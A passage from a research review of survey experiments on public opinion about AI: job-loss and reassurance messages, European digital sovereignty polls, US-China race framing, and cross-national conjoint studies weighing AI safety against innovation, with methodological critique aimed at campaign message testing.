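In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) tested the job-loss argument in reverse, by reassuring people and measuring how much their worry fell. The participants, studied in February and March 2019, were 3,066 Americans and 2,081 Germans aged 18 to 55 who had a job or were looking for one.

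One group read that digital technology does not necessarily reduce employment, because it can make firms more competitive. The text cited a study of robots in 17 advanced economies that found no overall loss of working hours. A second group read evidence from the same study that more qualified workers had displaced less qualified ones. The control group read neither text.

The reassuring text lowered worry about rising unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect that would equal 4.5 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30. Americans accounted for much of the change, although for most questions the samples were too small to establish a difference between the countries. The text about unskilled workers, which is closer to a real job-loss argument, had little effect in either country. Around 90% of people already expected automation to affect social groups unequally,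 so they learned little from the text.

In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, too, the optimistic speech had a larger effect in the United States (−5.7 points) than in Germany (−2.4) or Italy (+0.4). Both experiments suggest that Americans are easier to reassure than Germans, though neither shows it alone. Arntz and colleagues suggest that a scientific finding may be new to Americans if they get their views on automation from one-sided political sources. In the United States, people on the left were more worried about automation than people on the right, even after adjusting for their jobs, while in Germany political leaning made no such difference.

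Reassurance did not change the average demand for policy in either country, but two groups reacted in opposite ways. People who had expected technology to raise the value of human work wanted less intervention after the reassuring text, while people with neutral expectations wanted somewhat more. Arntz and colleagues tentatively suggest that the second group reacted this way because people ask politicians to manage a problem only when it looks manageable. If so, a very bleak job-loss message could reduce support for the law it is meant to promote.

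*Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) also found that a news story affected people's judgements more than their support for policies. The survey, in March 2022, covered about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. One group read a news story about a factory where new technology would put up to 150 people out of work and cut everyone else's wages. Another read that the technology would create some jobs, destroy others and possibly lower prices. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the firm's decision as fairer after the mixed story (3.68) than after the bleak one (3.23). Yet support for eight government policies, including a tax on automation, was practically the same in both groups.

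Every group got a story, so the bleak and mixed stories might both have raised support for these policies by the same amount. The result does show that leaving out the benefits of automation made the firm look worse without increasing demand for government action.

In a conjoint experiment, a third group in the same study judged tables of costs and benefits. Halving the product's price raised perceived fairness by 0.33 points, while keeping only 50 of 200 low-skilled workers instead of 150 lowered it by just 0.08. Campaigners who warn about layoffs may therefore struggle against opponents who promise cheaper cars. The results differed little across the four countries, according to Magistro and colleagues' appendix.

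### Seeing what AI can do

Watching a machine do one's own job is a stronger treatment than reading about other people's jobs. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and Stanig in which workers watched videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for restrictions, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not support for traditional redistribution.

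For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia gave 1,041 working-age adults in Britain three office tasks in July 2023: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult text. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

The users felt no greater risk to their own jobs and had a better opinion of AI, although Haslberger and colleagues had predicted in their preregistration that the users would fear more for their jobs and think worse of AI. The users were also less likely to support government limits on AI, but they favoured more generous social policies and placed themselves further to the left.

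Using ChatGPT had nearly the opposite effect to watching the videos. It increased support for social policy and reduced support for restrictions, while the videos changed views on restricting technology but not on redistribution. This may be because somebody who watches AI do the work sees a replacement, while somebody who uses it to improve an email sees a tool. Haslberger and colleagues think that the users expected to benefit themselves and wanted the state to help those who wouldn't. They had not preregistered this explanation, and all their participants already had ChatGPT accounts, which made them early adopters in July 2023.

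British workers also worry more about job losses in general than about losing their own jobs. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports an April survey in which 69% of workers were worried about the economic impact of job losses from AI, while 38% were worried about AI replacing them. Among the general public, 57% expected widespread unemployment and 22% expected jobs to disappear fast enough to cause civil unrest.

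Two thirds of the public (66%) already wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, while 53% supported a retraining tax on companies that replace workers with AI. A message about the tax might therefore win over more people than one about regulation, because fewer already supported it.

Retraining is also popular in the United States and Canada. Northeastern University describes an experiment by Magistro and others in which 6,000 people from the two countries read about job losses from either AI or offshoring. Supporters of different parties all preferred retraining to other responses to AI by a wide margin.

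### Do welfare states weaken the argument?

An American who loses a job may expect less help from the state than a German does. It is natural to think that the job-loss argument should therefore frighten Germans less. The idea contains at least three predictions, which can fail separately:

1. Where the safety net is strong, people are less worried about automation before reading anything.
2. Where it is strong, a warning about jobs has a smaller effect.
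3. Where it is weak, people prefer to block the threat, for example with trade barriers, instead of retraining or compensating those who lose out.

The evidence for the first prediction is mixed. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024) reports that workers in France, Germany, Italy and Spain had the most positive views of how automation affects pay and job security, while views in Australia, Britain and the United States were neutral or negative. But in Arntz and colleagues' control groups, the same share of Germans and Americans, a little over a quarter, worried about losing their own jobs to automation. More than half of each expected it to raise unemployment. Americans were gloomier only about particular groups. Almost 20% expected workers with just a high-school diploma to suffer substantially, compared with 4% of Germans.

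The three-country experiment gives the best test of the second prediction, but its results differ between Germany and Italy. The pessimistic speech had a smaller effect in Germany than in the United States, as predicted, though chance could explain that gap. The effect was largest in Italy, which *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* also counts among the countries with strong safety nets. The German and Italian effects average about 6.8 points, almost the same as the American effect. The difference between that average and the American effect has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so the welfare state could still have a moderate influence.

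In an experiment in Germany, Lergetporer and colleagues told randomly chosen workers how easily machines could automate their occupation. The information made them more concerned about their professional future and more willing to take further training, by five percentage points among those in highly automatable occupations. The speech by an invented politician may therefore have failed in Germany because it was general, rather than because Germans feel their jobs are safe.

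Magistro and colleagues made the third prediction, that protectionism would be especially popular in their four countries because all of them have relatively thin welfare states. People who had read the bleak news story preferred retraining, which averaged 4.0 out of 5, to restrictions on trade (3.3) and on skilled immigration (3.0). This counts against the prediction, but not decisively, because the study included no country with a generous welfare state, where protectionism might be even less popular.

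More experiments like these would help only slowly, because each new country adds just one case and countries differ in many ways besides their safety nets. Italy and Germany, for example, also differ in their parties, wages and trust in government. A quicker test would vary what people within each country read about its safety net. Two groups would read the pessimistic speech, and one of them would also read about the benefits and retraining the state offers people who lose their jobs. A control group would read nothing. If welfare states weaken the argument because people feel protected, the reminder should reduce fear most in countries where the help is generous. If it makes no difference even in Germany, researchers will need another explanation for why the speech had so little effect there.

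## Sovereignty arguments in Europe and the race with China in the United States

Researchers can't give Germans and Americans the same sovereignty message, because Germans depend on American AI but not vice versa. "Sovereignty" therefore covers two different arguments. The dependence argument, common in Europe, is that a foreign company or government could switch off AI that the country relies on. The race argument, common in the United States, is that China will overtake America and use its lead to dominate. A country can have one problem without the other. For example, if China took the lead, American hospitals could still run entirely on American software.

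### Both arguments can support or oppose regulation

| Argument | For regulation | Against regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | *A foreign president could switch off our hospitals' AI. Keep foreign suppliers out of public contracts.* | *We depend on American AI because our own firms are drowning in paperwork. Cut the rules and let them grow.* |
| Race | *China is trying to steal our best AI. Make the companies lock it up.* | *China won't wait while our companies fill in safety forms.* |

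I made up these messages, but politicians and lobbyists use similar ones. Trindade Pereira's *Europeans want less dependence on foreign technologies, study finds* describes a draft EU law that would effectively bar non-European companies from public contracts in sectors such as defence and healthcare. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, also appeals to sovereignty, but to argue against such rules. It thinks Europe can become more independent by building its own digital capabilities without shutting out foreign partners (BSA, 2026).

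In the United States, the race argument mostly helps opponents of regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who opposed AI safety regulation on the grounds that the greatest risk of AI is Chinese global dominance. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) blames talk of an arms race for the sacrifice of domestic rules. But China can also be an argument for rules. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI, 2025), in a poll question on mandatory cybersecurity for AI companies, gave protection from "foreign adversaries like China" as the supporters' reason. *Disfavored Nation*, a survey report from the conservative think tank American Compass, accompanies a proposal to restrict exports of AI chips.

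An experiment that measures only "support for AI regulation" could miss the effect of a persuasive message. For example, a text about Europe's dependence on American firms might convince every reader, but lead half of them to want stricter rules for American firms and the other half to want fewer rules for European firms. The average effect on support for regulation could then be zero. Researchers need to ask about specific policies and say which countries' companies each policy would bind.

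### Two European studies of dependence

For *Rally Around the Regulatory Polity?*, Heermann and Bien ran survey experiments in Germany, France, Poland, Spain and Sweden in December 2025 and January 2026. In one, they told participants about the Trump administration's demands that the EU abandon its digital regulation, then measured their preferences on regulation and industrial policy. Some Europeans might defend the rules because an outsider attacked them, which political scientists call a rally-around-the-flag effect. Others might be willing to give up some rules in return for lower tariffs.

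Heermann and Bien expect people who feel threatened or worry about digital dependence to support policy packages that put more weight on sovereignty, though fear of economic retaliation from China or the United States can reduce that support. If so, the same message could raise support for sovereignty in a country that feels secure and lower it in one whose exporters have a lot to lose.

Their other experiment combines a message with a conjoint task. People chose between digital policy packages, and some of them first read about Europe's dependence on either China or the United States. This fixes the main weakness of an ordinary conjoint experiment, in which everyone reads the same introduction. For example, if Germans chose the more sovereignist package 54% of the time without a message, 60% after reading about dependence on the United States and 57% after reading about dependence on China,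 the effects would be 6 and 3 percentage points. If the effects were reversed in Poland, a campaigner could use the dependence argument in both countries but would have to name a different foreign power in each.

The conference abstract doesn't report what Heermann and Bien found. In March 2026, 76% of Germans, 74% of Spaniards, 69% of the French and 63% of Poles agreed that it was time for Europe to go its own way from the United States, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Europe's Call for Greater Independence* (2026). Polls like this show only people's starting opinions, so Poland's lower figure doesn't mean that a sovereignty argument would fail there.

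The experiments may also already be out of date. Trindade Pereira reports that the Trump administration has since cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models. When Heermann and Bien did their fieldwork, a warning that Washington could switch off Europe's AI was speculation, but now it has a precedent. Real events seem to make loss-of-control messages much more persuasive. Engagious found that conservatives in its American focus groups were unimpressed when AI executives warned of catastrophe. After it replaced those warnings with the Hugging Face incident, later groups found the danger much more plausible. Real events could also make warnings about dependence more persuasive, although Engagious did not randomly assign participants to hear one version or the other.

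König and Leidorf-Tidå, in *Who supports digital sovereignty regarding artificial intelligence?*, surveyed people in Lithuania, the Netherlands, Romania and Sweden, chosen because attitudes to the United States and China differ between them. They investigated whether people support sovereignty in AI even if this means promoting applications that cost more and perform worse. The trade-off is realistic, because a European government that gives up the best American models may have to accept both drawbacks.

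König and Leidorf-Tidå test several possible explanations for people's answers: enthusiasm for AI, support for state intervention in general, nationalism, Eurocentrism, and trust in the EU and in American and Chinese technology companies. Their abstract gives no results either. Results would show who already supports AI sovereignty, but not which argument persuades people. The study also combines price and quality, which makes a refusal hard to interpret. Someone might pay 10% more for a European chatbot but refuse to let a hospital use a worse diagnostic system.

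In *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, Heering and Voeten use a German experiment to examine how people weigh sovereignty against the environmental and economic drawbacks of data centres, which can raise electricity prices and provoke local opposition. Campaigners for European AI will have to make their case to people who live near these data centres.

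### How the wording changes European support

Two YouGov polls, taken a month apart in the same five countries, seem to conflict on whether Europeans want to give up American technology. In March 2026, YouGov asked people whether it was a good idea to replace American data storage, video conferencing, email and payment services with European ones. In April, it asked people to choose whether Europeans should be free to use any provider, wherever it is headquartered, or only providers headquartered in the EU.

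| Country | Replacing US services is a good idea (March) | Free choice of provider (April) | Only EU providers (April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 67% | 57% | 24% |
| Germany | 65% | 57% | 27% |
| Spain | 64% | 65% | 22% |
| France | 58% | 52% | 29% |
| Poland | 49% | 67% | 21% |

The March figures come from *Digital sovereignty*, a newsletter by Scott, the journalist who worked on the questions with YouGov, and the April figures come from YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2026). In Spain, 64% and 65% add up to 129%, so if both samples represent the country, at least 29% of Spaniards hold both views. The two views are compatible, since a person can want the government to move its files to a European company without wanting to ban other people from using Gmail.

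The order of the countries changes too. France was second from the bottom in March, but in April it had the highest share of people who would allow only EU providers. The country where the dependence argument has the most support therefore varies with the policy it is used to justify.

Polish support for replacing US technology was low in March mostly because many people had no opinion. Scott (2026), in *Almost Two-Thirds of Europeans Back Replacing US Tech, Poll Finds*, reports that 38% of Poles were undecided. That leaves about 13% who thought replacement was a bad idea, the same as the average for the five countries. Among Poles who took a side, 79% (49/62) were in favour, compared with about 83% (62/75) across all five countries.

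Scott may be right that the undecided quarter of Europeans are open to persuasion and will decide the debate, but people can also be undecided because the subject bores them, and then a message may do nothing. Feasibility may be the bigger obstacle in Germany, where only 12% thought replacing American services was a bad idea but 51% thought it was unrealistic. A campaigner there might do better to describe a ministry that has already switched than to explain why dependence is dangerous. The French were more optimistic, with 45% calling the change realistic and 32% unrealistic, even though 89% had heard little or nothing about their government's plan to replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams.

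BSA commissioned the April poll and also lobbies on the poll's subject. It wants governments to buy technology according to security, performance and value for money, not where a supplier has its headquarters. Its members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, according to Aline Blankertz (2026), who criticised the poll in a social media post. The poll's wording favours BSA's position, although YouGov published it in full and BSA's interest in the subject doesn't make the answers false.

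The question about free choice began with "Assuming that all tech providers follow EU rules". Blankertz objects that this assumption removes one of the main reasons to worry about dependence, because the American government is using the strong position of American companies to demand weaker rules. Many Europeans want action when an American company breaks the rules. In January, YouGov had told people in five countries that the EU had fined X, formerly Twitter. In each country, between 60% and 78% wanted the EU to take further action if X did not fix the problem. A poll without BSA's assumption might well have found less support for free choice. YouGov could check this by including the clause for a random half of the sample.

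BSA also reports that only 8% of people named headquarters in the EU or an allied country among their two main criteria for choosing a provider, while 43% named data security. It concludes that Europeans judge technology by what it does, what it costs and how well it protects their data, not by where the company is based. But someone who fears that American authorities could read a German company's email might well have ticked "data security". The category "EU or an allied country" also doesn't separate European companies from American ones, because many people would count the United States as an ally.

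Sponsors on the other side also publish polls. Proton (2026), a European email provider that competes with Gmail, reports that 65% of respondents to its survey want to rely more on European companies.

### The price of independence

In the 2026 Eurobarometer, a survey for the European Commission, support for European technology was lower when people were asked about paying more for it themselves. Across the EU, 85% of people supported investment in digital infrastructure developed in the EU, and 82% wanted to reduce dependence on technology from outside it (European Commission, 2026). Only 58% said they would switch to an EU provider even at a higher cost (Europalov, *Digital Decade*, 2026). The 24-point gap between the last two figures doesn't measure the effect of price alone, because one question was about policy and the other was about people's own behaviour.

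Countries also differ much more once there is a trade-off. Trindade Pereira reports that willingness to switch ranged from 76% in Denmark to 35% in Estonia, with 73% in Sweden and Croatia and 45% in Bulgaria and Czechia. Johan Linåker, a Swedish researcher, told Trindade Pereira that American threats against Greenland had stirred the Danes, and that some eastern European countries see digital tools as a commodity and have other priorities. Croatia doesn't fit that pattern, and indifference to digital tools hardly explains Estonia's figure, since its government is one of the most digital in the world. Estonians may be satisfied with what they have, or afraid of annoying an ally they need against Russia.

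When asked what would encourage them to switch, 50% of people chose greater security and reliability, 49% chose better protection of personal data, and only 33% chose reduced dependence on countries outside the EU. A campaigner could reasonably start with a message about data safety instead of sovereignty, but it needs testing against a control group.

Most of these questions were about digital technology in general. AI could be different, because a European email service can be as good as an American one, while the best AI models are harder to replace. A survey for Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Mehrheit der Europäer:innen befürwortet digitale Alternativen aus Europa* (2026) did include AI, and 67% of people across the EU favoured European AI applications and social media. The European Commission reports that 80% of Eurobarometer respondents wanted AI carefully regulated to ensure safety, even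 if this constrained developers. Most Europeans would therefore initially oppose a politician who used sovereignty as a reason to cut safety rules.

### What Americans think about the race

Americans see the race with China as less urgent than some of their politicians do. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% think it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, while 22% think it not too important or not important at all. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to consider it extremely or very important (54% compared with 34%), and people aged 65 and over are more than twice as likely as those under 30 (56% compared with 26%).

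Many Americans also think their country is already behind in AI. 36% say China is more advanced, 12% say the United States is, and a third aren't sure. A message that China might overtake America will sound out of date to the 36%. It could still persuade them to try to catch up, but it could also convince them there is no lead worth protecting.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half thought the same about competing with China. But people rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them.

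When pollsters make people choose between AI safety and staying ahead of China, the result seems to depend on the wording. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority of voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet people were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. "Stricter rules" may sound like a smaller sacrifice than "slowing down". The polls were also five months apart, so opinion may have changed.

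### Do race messages change American minds?

A randomised test of race messages is now several years old. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, told all their respondents that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. The control group read nothing more. Each of the other three groups read a short news article:

- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quote from a senior National Security Council official.
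- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quote from Elon Musk.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quote from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

All participants then said how far they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this might worsen the arms race, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average, they weakly agreed with both.

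The article about staying ahead of China made no clear difference to either answer. Only the article with Musk's warning did, by lowering agreement with military investment. Zhang and Dafoe describe the fall as 27%, which may not mean 27 percentage points. Three articles and two statements gave six tests. If the tests were independent and none of the articles had an effect, there would still be a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of at least one result significant at the 5% level. The Hawking article gave the same warning of war without the same result, which is another reason to be cautious about the Musk finding, although people may have trusted Musk more on the subject or disliked the Hawking article for its appeal to common humanity.

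Zhang and Dafoe suggest that campaigners need to explain the trade-off between military investment and cooperation, since many people see no conflict between the two. They also report that readers of the Musk article were more likely to treat the policies as mutually exclusive, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between the two answers was −0.12 in that group and −0.06 in the control group (*Appendix C*). With about 500 people in each group, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

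The experiment can't show what happens when people first hear about a race, because the control group heard about it too. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, came closer to testing this by asking the same people the same question before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%, but 50% still preferred policies that put limits on AI.

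The poll had no control group, so it has the same weakness as Georgiadis's American-Dutch surveys. But its result is compatible with Zhang and Dafoe's. Mentioning a Chinese threat may move some people towards faster development, while an official's quote adds little once they know about the race. Researchers could test this with a control group that reads nothing about China.

Rivalry seems to matter most for opinions about weapons. Gallup found that 39% of Americans supported developing autonomous weapons that use AI and 48% opposed it, but 53% would support developing them if other countries did so first. This fits the idea that people can fear AI weapons and still want their own army to have them. However, Gallup only asked people to imagine a different situation and didn't try to convince them that it was real, so the difference isn't a treatment effect.

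In the Engagious focus groups of July and August 2026, conservatives worried more than liberals did that foreign countries, above all China, might obtain AI chips and use them against America. Some conservative men also worried that China would face no limits if America regulated itself. Most of these men still supported a binding international agreement. Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment can examine this preference more widely because it varies whether rules are national or international.

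Engagious ended its pro-safety message with a list of policies that included stronger export controls on AI chips. A campaigner speaking to conservatives could therefore present export controls and a treaty as the answer to the race with China instead of avoiding the subject. The evidence for this comes from a small number of people in focus groups. Testing it would require an experiment that compares a safety message with and without those two policies.

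### The same race seen from China

To test a race message in China as well as the United States, researchers would have to swap the countries when they translate it, because *China is about to overtake America* is a warning to Americans but good news to many Chinese people. The swapped message, *America is pulling ahead of China*, still tells a different story, because the leader is extending its lead instead of losing it. Any difference between the effects in the two countries could therefore come from the message or the audience.

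Zhang and Zu, in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, avoid part of this problem with a design that works in both countries. They describe a technology, either AI or electric cars, and vary how advanced it is and whether it comes from the participant's own country, a friendly country or a competitor. They then ask whether the government should restrict or encourage its use. An American judging a Chinese AI system can therefore read nearly the same description as a Chinese person judging an American one. In effect, this tests the dependence argument on people in the two countries where the race argument is more common.

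The researchers planned samples of 2,200 people in each country, but their 2025 conference poster reports only a pilot with 199 Americans. Support for encouraging a technology was about 0.6 points lower if the technology was foreign, on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.10. On average, the technology's level of advancement made no clear difference. The pilot was too small to show much about whether support is higher when the owner is friendly rather than a competitor, and the poster includes no Chinese results.

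In a survey published by the Jamestown Foundation, students at elite Chinese universities leaned towards the view that safe AI requires cooperation with the United States. These students are hardly typical of the Chinese public, so the result is only a hint about wider opinion. The survey also did not test whether a message about American dominance would change their minds.

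## How seven publics weigh safety against innovation

Rules that make AI safer may slow growth or let a rival country get ahead, so people can accept that AI is dangerous and still think the rules aren't worth the drawbacks. Lundgren and Tallberg used their conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries to measure how people weigh safety against innovation, which is close to growth. They did not include national advantage as an option.

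### Reading one choice

Here is a sample pair of proposals, which respondents could see for AI in the workplace, in policing or in warfare:

| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The regulation would strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
| Who would develop it | government authorities | technology firms |
| Level at which it would apply | national | international |

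Someone who picks Proposal 1 may care about safety, trust the government more than companies, or want each country to make its own rules. A single choice doesn't show which of these reasons mattered. But each person saw nine pairs of proposals whose features varied at random, so safety proposals came with government authorities and national rules as often as innovation proposals did.

People chose about 56% of the safety proposals and 44% of the innovation proposals. The difference between these marginal means is the 12-point gap that Lundgren and Tallberg report (12.5 in the supplement). Only four out of seven pairs set a safety proposal against an innovation proposal, and in those pairs people chose safety about 61% of the time (50 + 6.25 ÷ (4/7)).

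The preference for safety looks milder in the separate ratings. On the scale from 1 to 7, a safety purpose raised a proposal's average rating by only 0.22 points. Even the least popular combination, national rules that companies write to promote innovation, averaged about 4.5, above the midpoint of 4, so people generally liked both kinds of proposal.

### The same direction, very different strength

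The table gives the gaps in percentage points, from the supplement. A minus sign means people leaned the other way, and an asterisk marks gaps not statistically significant at the 5% level. The second column is calculated from the first. The last column gives average agreement that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Chose safety when purposes differed | Government over companies | International over national | AI requires regulation |
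|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | 69% | +5.2 | +3.4 | 5.54 |
| Germany | +21.0 | 68% | +5.7 | +4.2 | 5.30 |
| United States | +16.8 | 65% | +2.8 | +0.4* | 5.40 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | 62% | −3.0* | +7.0 | 5.07 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | 58% | −2.6 | +4.6 | 5.28 |
| India | +3.0* | 53% | +1.6* | +5.4 | 4.77 |
| China | +1.3* | 51% | +10.5 | −4.0 | 5.59 |

All seven publics lean towards safety over innovation. The lean is strong in Britain and Germany, and clearly larger in both than in the United States, but the British and German results are too close to rank. In China, the lean is very small and could be due to chance (p = 0.072).

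Lundgren and Tallberg call India's preference modest and single out only China's as not significant, but in their supplement India's also falls just short of significance. The Indian result is imprecise because only 5% of the respondents had little education, and the polling company Dynata gave them extra weight to match the population. One Indian respondent could count about 60 times as much as another. The Indian sample is about as informative as 300 equally weighted people, by a standard approximation, 2,060 / (1 + 2.39²), where 2.39 is the standard deviation of the weights. Without the weights, both the Indian and the Chinese preferences become significant, but the samples are then more educated than the countries' populations.

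Careless answers don't seem to explain India's small gap either. Random answers shrink any gap, and 53% of Indian respondents failed a demanding attention check, the highest share of the seven. But the results changed little when Lundgren and Tallberg kept only those who passed.

Agreement that AI requires regulation is highest in China, but the preference for safety as the purpose of regulation is smallest there. A campaigner who saw only the first result could easily think that the Chinese public wants caution. Chinese respondents also rated every kind of proposal higher than people elsewhere did, possibly because they tend to use the top of the scale. Making people choose between two proposals is a better way to compare countries, because nobody can choose both.

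### Who should make the rules, and at what level

Chinese respondents had the strongest preference for government authorities over companies. Germans, Britons and Americans also preferred the government, while Brazilians leaned slightly towards companies.

The domain made more difference to this question than to the purpose of the rules:

| Gap in percentage points | Workplace | Policing | Warfare |
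|---|---|---|---|
| Safety over innovation | +12.1 | +11.8 | +13.7 |
| Government over companies | +0.6* | +4.6 | +3.4 |
| International over national | +2.2 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

The preference for government is also less solid than the preference for safety. Each person judged the three domains in random order, and the preference for government was 4.0 points stronger in the second domain they judged than in the first, and 2.9 points stronger in the third than in the first. Since the overall average is 2.9 points, the preference must have been only about half a point in the first domain. People may have come to favor government more as they compared more proposals. The order made no significant difference to the preference for safety.

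International rules were more popular than national ones in five countries. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, especially for warfare, and Americans had no clear preference, even for warfare. Conservative men in Engagious' focus groups supported a binding international agreement. Lundgren and Tallberg's results suggest that an American campaigner could propose international rules without losing much support, but shouldn't expect the word "international" to win any. The proposals didn't say which countries would join, though, and Americans might prefer an agreement that binds China to one that doesn't.

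Combining the three features gives a predicted share of choices for each possible set of rules. Across all countries, respondents would choose international safety rules made by governments most often, 59% of the time, and national innovation rules made by companies least often, 41% of the time. Lundgren and Tallberg compare these international rules with the EU's AI Act and these national rules with current American policy. Americans would choose the international rules 60% of the time and the national ones 40%. Chinese respondents would choose national rules made by the government 58% of the time if the purpose was safety and 57% if it was innovation.

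### From preferences to persuasion

Nobody in this experiment read an argument for one side, so the 22-point British gap, like baseline concern, measures people's views before a campaign tries to change them. It suggests that a campaigner in Britain or Germany can spend less time defending safety as a goal and more on a particular law. A message could change more people's choices in China and India, but the experiment can't show whether it would.

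People who saw AI as a risk preferred safety more strongly than people who saw it as an opportunity. This does not show that a message which raises perceived risk would also strengthen the preference for safety, because perceived risk was not randomly assigned and the comparison pools all seven countries. Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI, so they probably make up a large part of the group that saw it as an opportunity, and some of the difference between the groups may be a difference between China and the other six countries.

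The same problem affects the finding that elites care less about safety. The gap was 8.5 points smaller among people with a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. But 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese sample had high incomes, compared with about 13% in Britain, Germany and the United States. Elite respondents are therefore more likely than others to come from countries where the preference for safety is weak.

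The labels also matter, because *people's safety against AI harms* refers to the people who would benefit and *technological innovation in AI* doesn't. If the second label had been *better-paid jobs through AI*, the gap might have been much smaller, perhaps by different amounts in different countries.

Researchers could use the design to test persuasion by giving a random half of each sample an argument for caution before respondents make their choices. With 2,010 Germans, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 4 points in the gap. The Indian sample has uneven weights, so the change would have to be about 9 points for the same chance of detection.

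*Preferences over AI Regulation*, by Gallego and Kuo, comes closer to testing arguments. They surveyed large samples in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States between April and August 2024, and studied arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulation, and ways to regulate AI without the government. All three kinds of argument affected support for regulation in most of the countries and on many topics, including misinformation, discrimination and the replacement of workers. Across most topics, mentioning the costs of regulation reduced support the most.

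This matters for campaigners who only compare a warning with no message at all, since real opponents will bring up the costs. Arguments about costs aren't necessarily better, since warnings may have little room to raise support where most people already favor regulation. Gallego and Kuo conclude that the costs can reduce people's concern about AI, but they report a fall in support for regulation. People may stay just as worried but decide that the costs of regulation are too high. Their conference abstract implies random assignment without stating it and gives no figures for individual countries.

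Another large survey also found that people's main worries differed from the rules they most supported. In *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv tested support for international agreements in a conjoint experiment with 45,135 people in the same six countries. When asked directly about their concerns, people most often named autonomous weapons and job losses, but when they chose between agreements, the protection of personal data attracted the most support. Gallego and colleagues suggest that people may expect international rules to work better for privacy than for weapons or jobs. A campaigner who asks only what frightens people could therefore choose a treaty subject with less public support.

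### Risks and benefits in Germany and China

Two smaller studies examine how people combine risks and benefits when they judge AI. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 52 people from Germany with 60 from China, recruited through friends, colleagues and relatives. Most were young and highly educated. Each person rated 15 of 71 statements about AI in ten years, such as "knows my secrets" or "improves our health".

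On scales from −100 to 100, the German participants saw more risk on average than the Chinese participants (18 compared with 4) and less benefit (7 compared with 22). The Germans' overall judgement was negative, at −12, while the Chinese participants' was positive, at 20.

Brauner and colleagues then calculated how closely the overall judgement of each statement followed its perceived risk and benefit. Among the Germans, benefit had a weight of 0.72 and risk −0.34. Among the Chinese participants, the weights were nearly equal in size, at 0.48 and −0.46. The Germans saw more risk, but their judgements depended more on benefit. If this difference were reliable, a warning about risks might sway opinion more in China than in Germany, the opposite of what the averages suggest.

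The difference between the German and Chinese participants in how they weigh risk and benefit is probably not reliable. Judging by the published standard errors, chance could explain the difference in either weight, and on average only 11 Germans and 13 Chinese participants rated each statement. The two groups differ more clearly in their starting points. For a statement with neutral risk and benefit, the model predicts a judgement of about −10 among the Germans and +10 among the Chinese participants.

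### Cleaning robots and cars in Britain and the Gulf

Rahman, Babiker and colleagues surveyed 316 Britons and 323 Arabs from the Gulf states in late 2023 for *Revisiting the interplay of risks, expected benefits, and ethical implications of AI*. The researchers described a cleaning robot and a smart car, each with low or high automation, in random order. Participants rated their ethical concern from 0 to 10.

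| Scenario | Britons | Gulf Arabs |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning robot, low automation | 2.90 | 4.83 |
| Cleaning robot, high automation | 3.05 | 4.48 |
| Smart car, low automation | 5.18 | 5.54 |
| Smart car, high automation | 6.49 | 5.76 |

The Gulf respondents were more concerned than the Britons about the robots and less concerned about the highly automated car. Britons distinguished much more sharply between the harmless robots and the dangerous car. Which public is more worried about AI therefore depends on the machine, and the choice of example would probably matter more in a message aimed at Britons.

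In both groups, people who saw more risk had more ethical concern. In the two car scenarios, people who expected more benefits had less. The link between risk and concern was stronger among people who expected more benefits. Rahman and colleagues conclude that expected benefits weaken this link, but their estimates are positive, which means that benefits strengthen it. Expecting benefits therefore went with less concern mainly among people who saw little risk. Among Gulf respondents whose perceived risk from the highly automated car was one standard deviation above average, expected benefits made practically no difference to their concern (−0.16 + 0.19 = 0.03).

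If this pattern is causal, opponents who promise benefits will mostly reassure people who weren't very worried. But Rahman and colleagues randomised the machines, not the risks and benefits people saw in them. Neither this study nor the German-Chinese one gave participants an argument for or against caution.

### Message tests beyond Europe and the English-speaking countries

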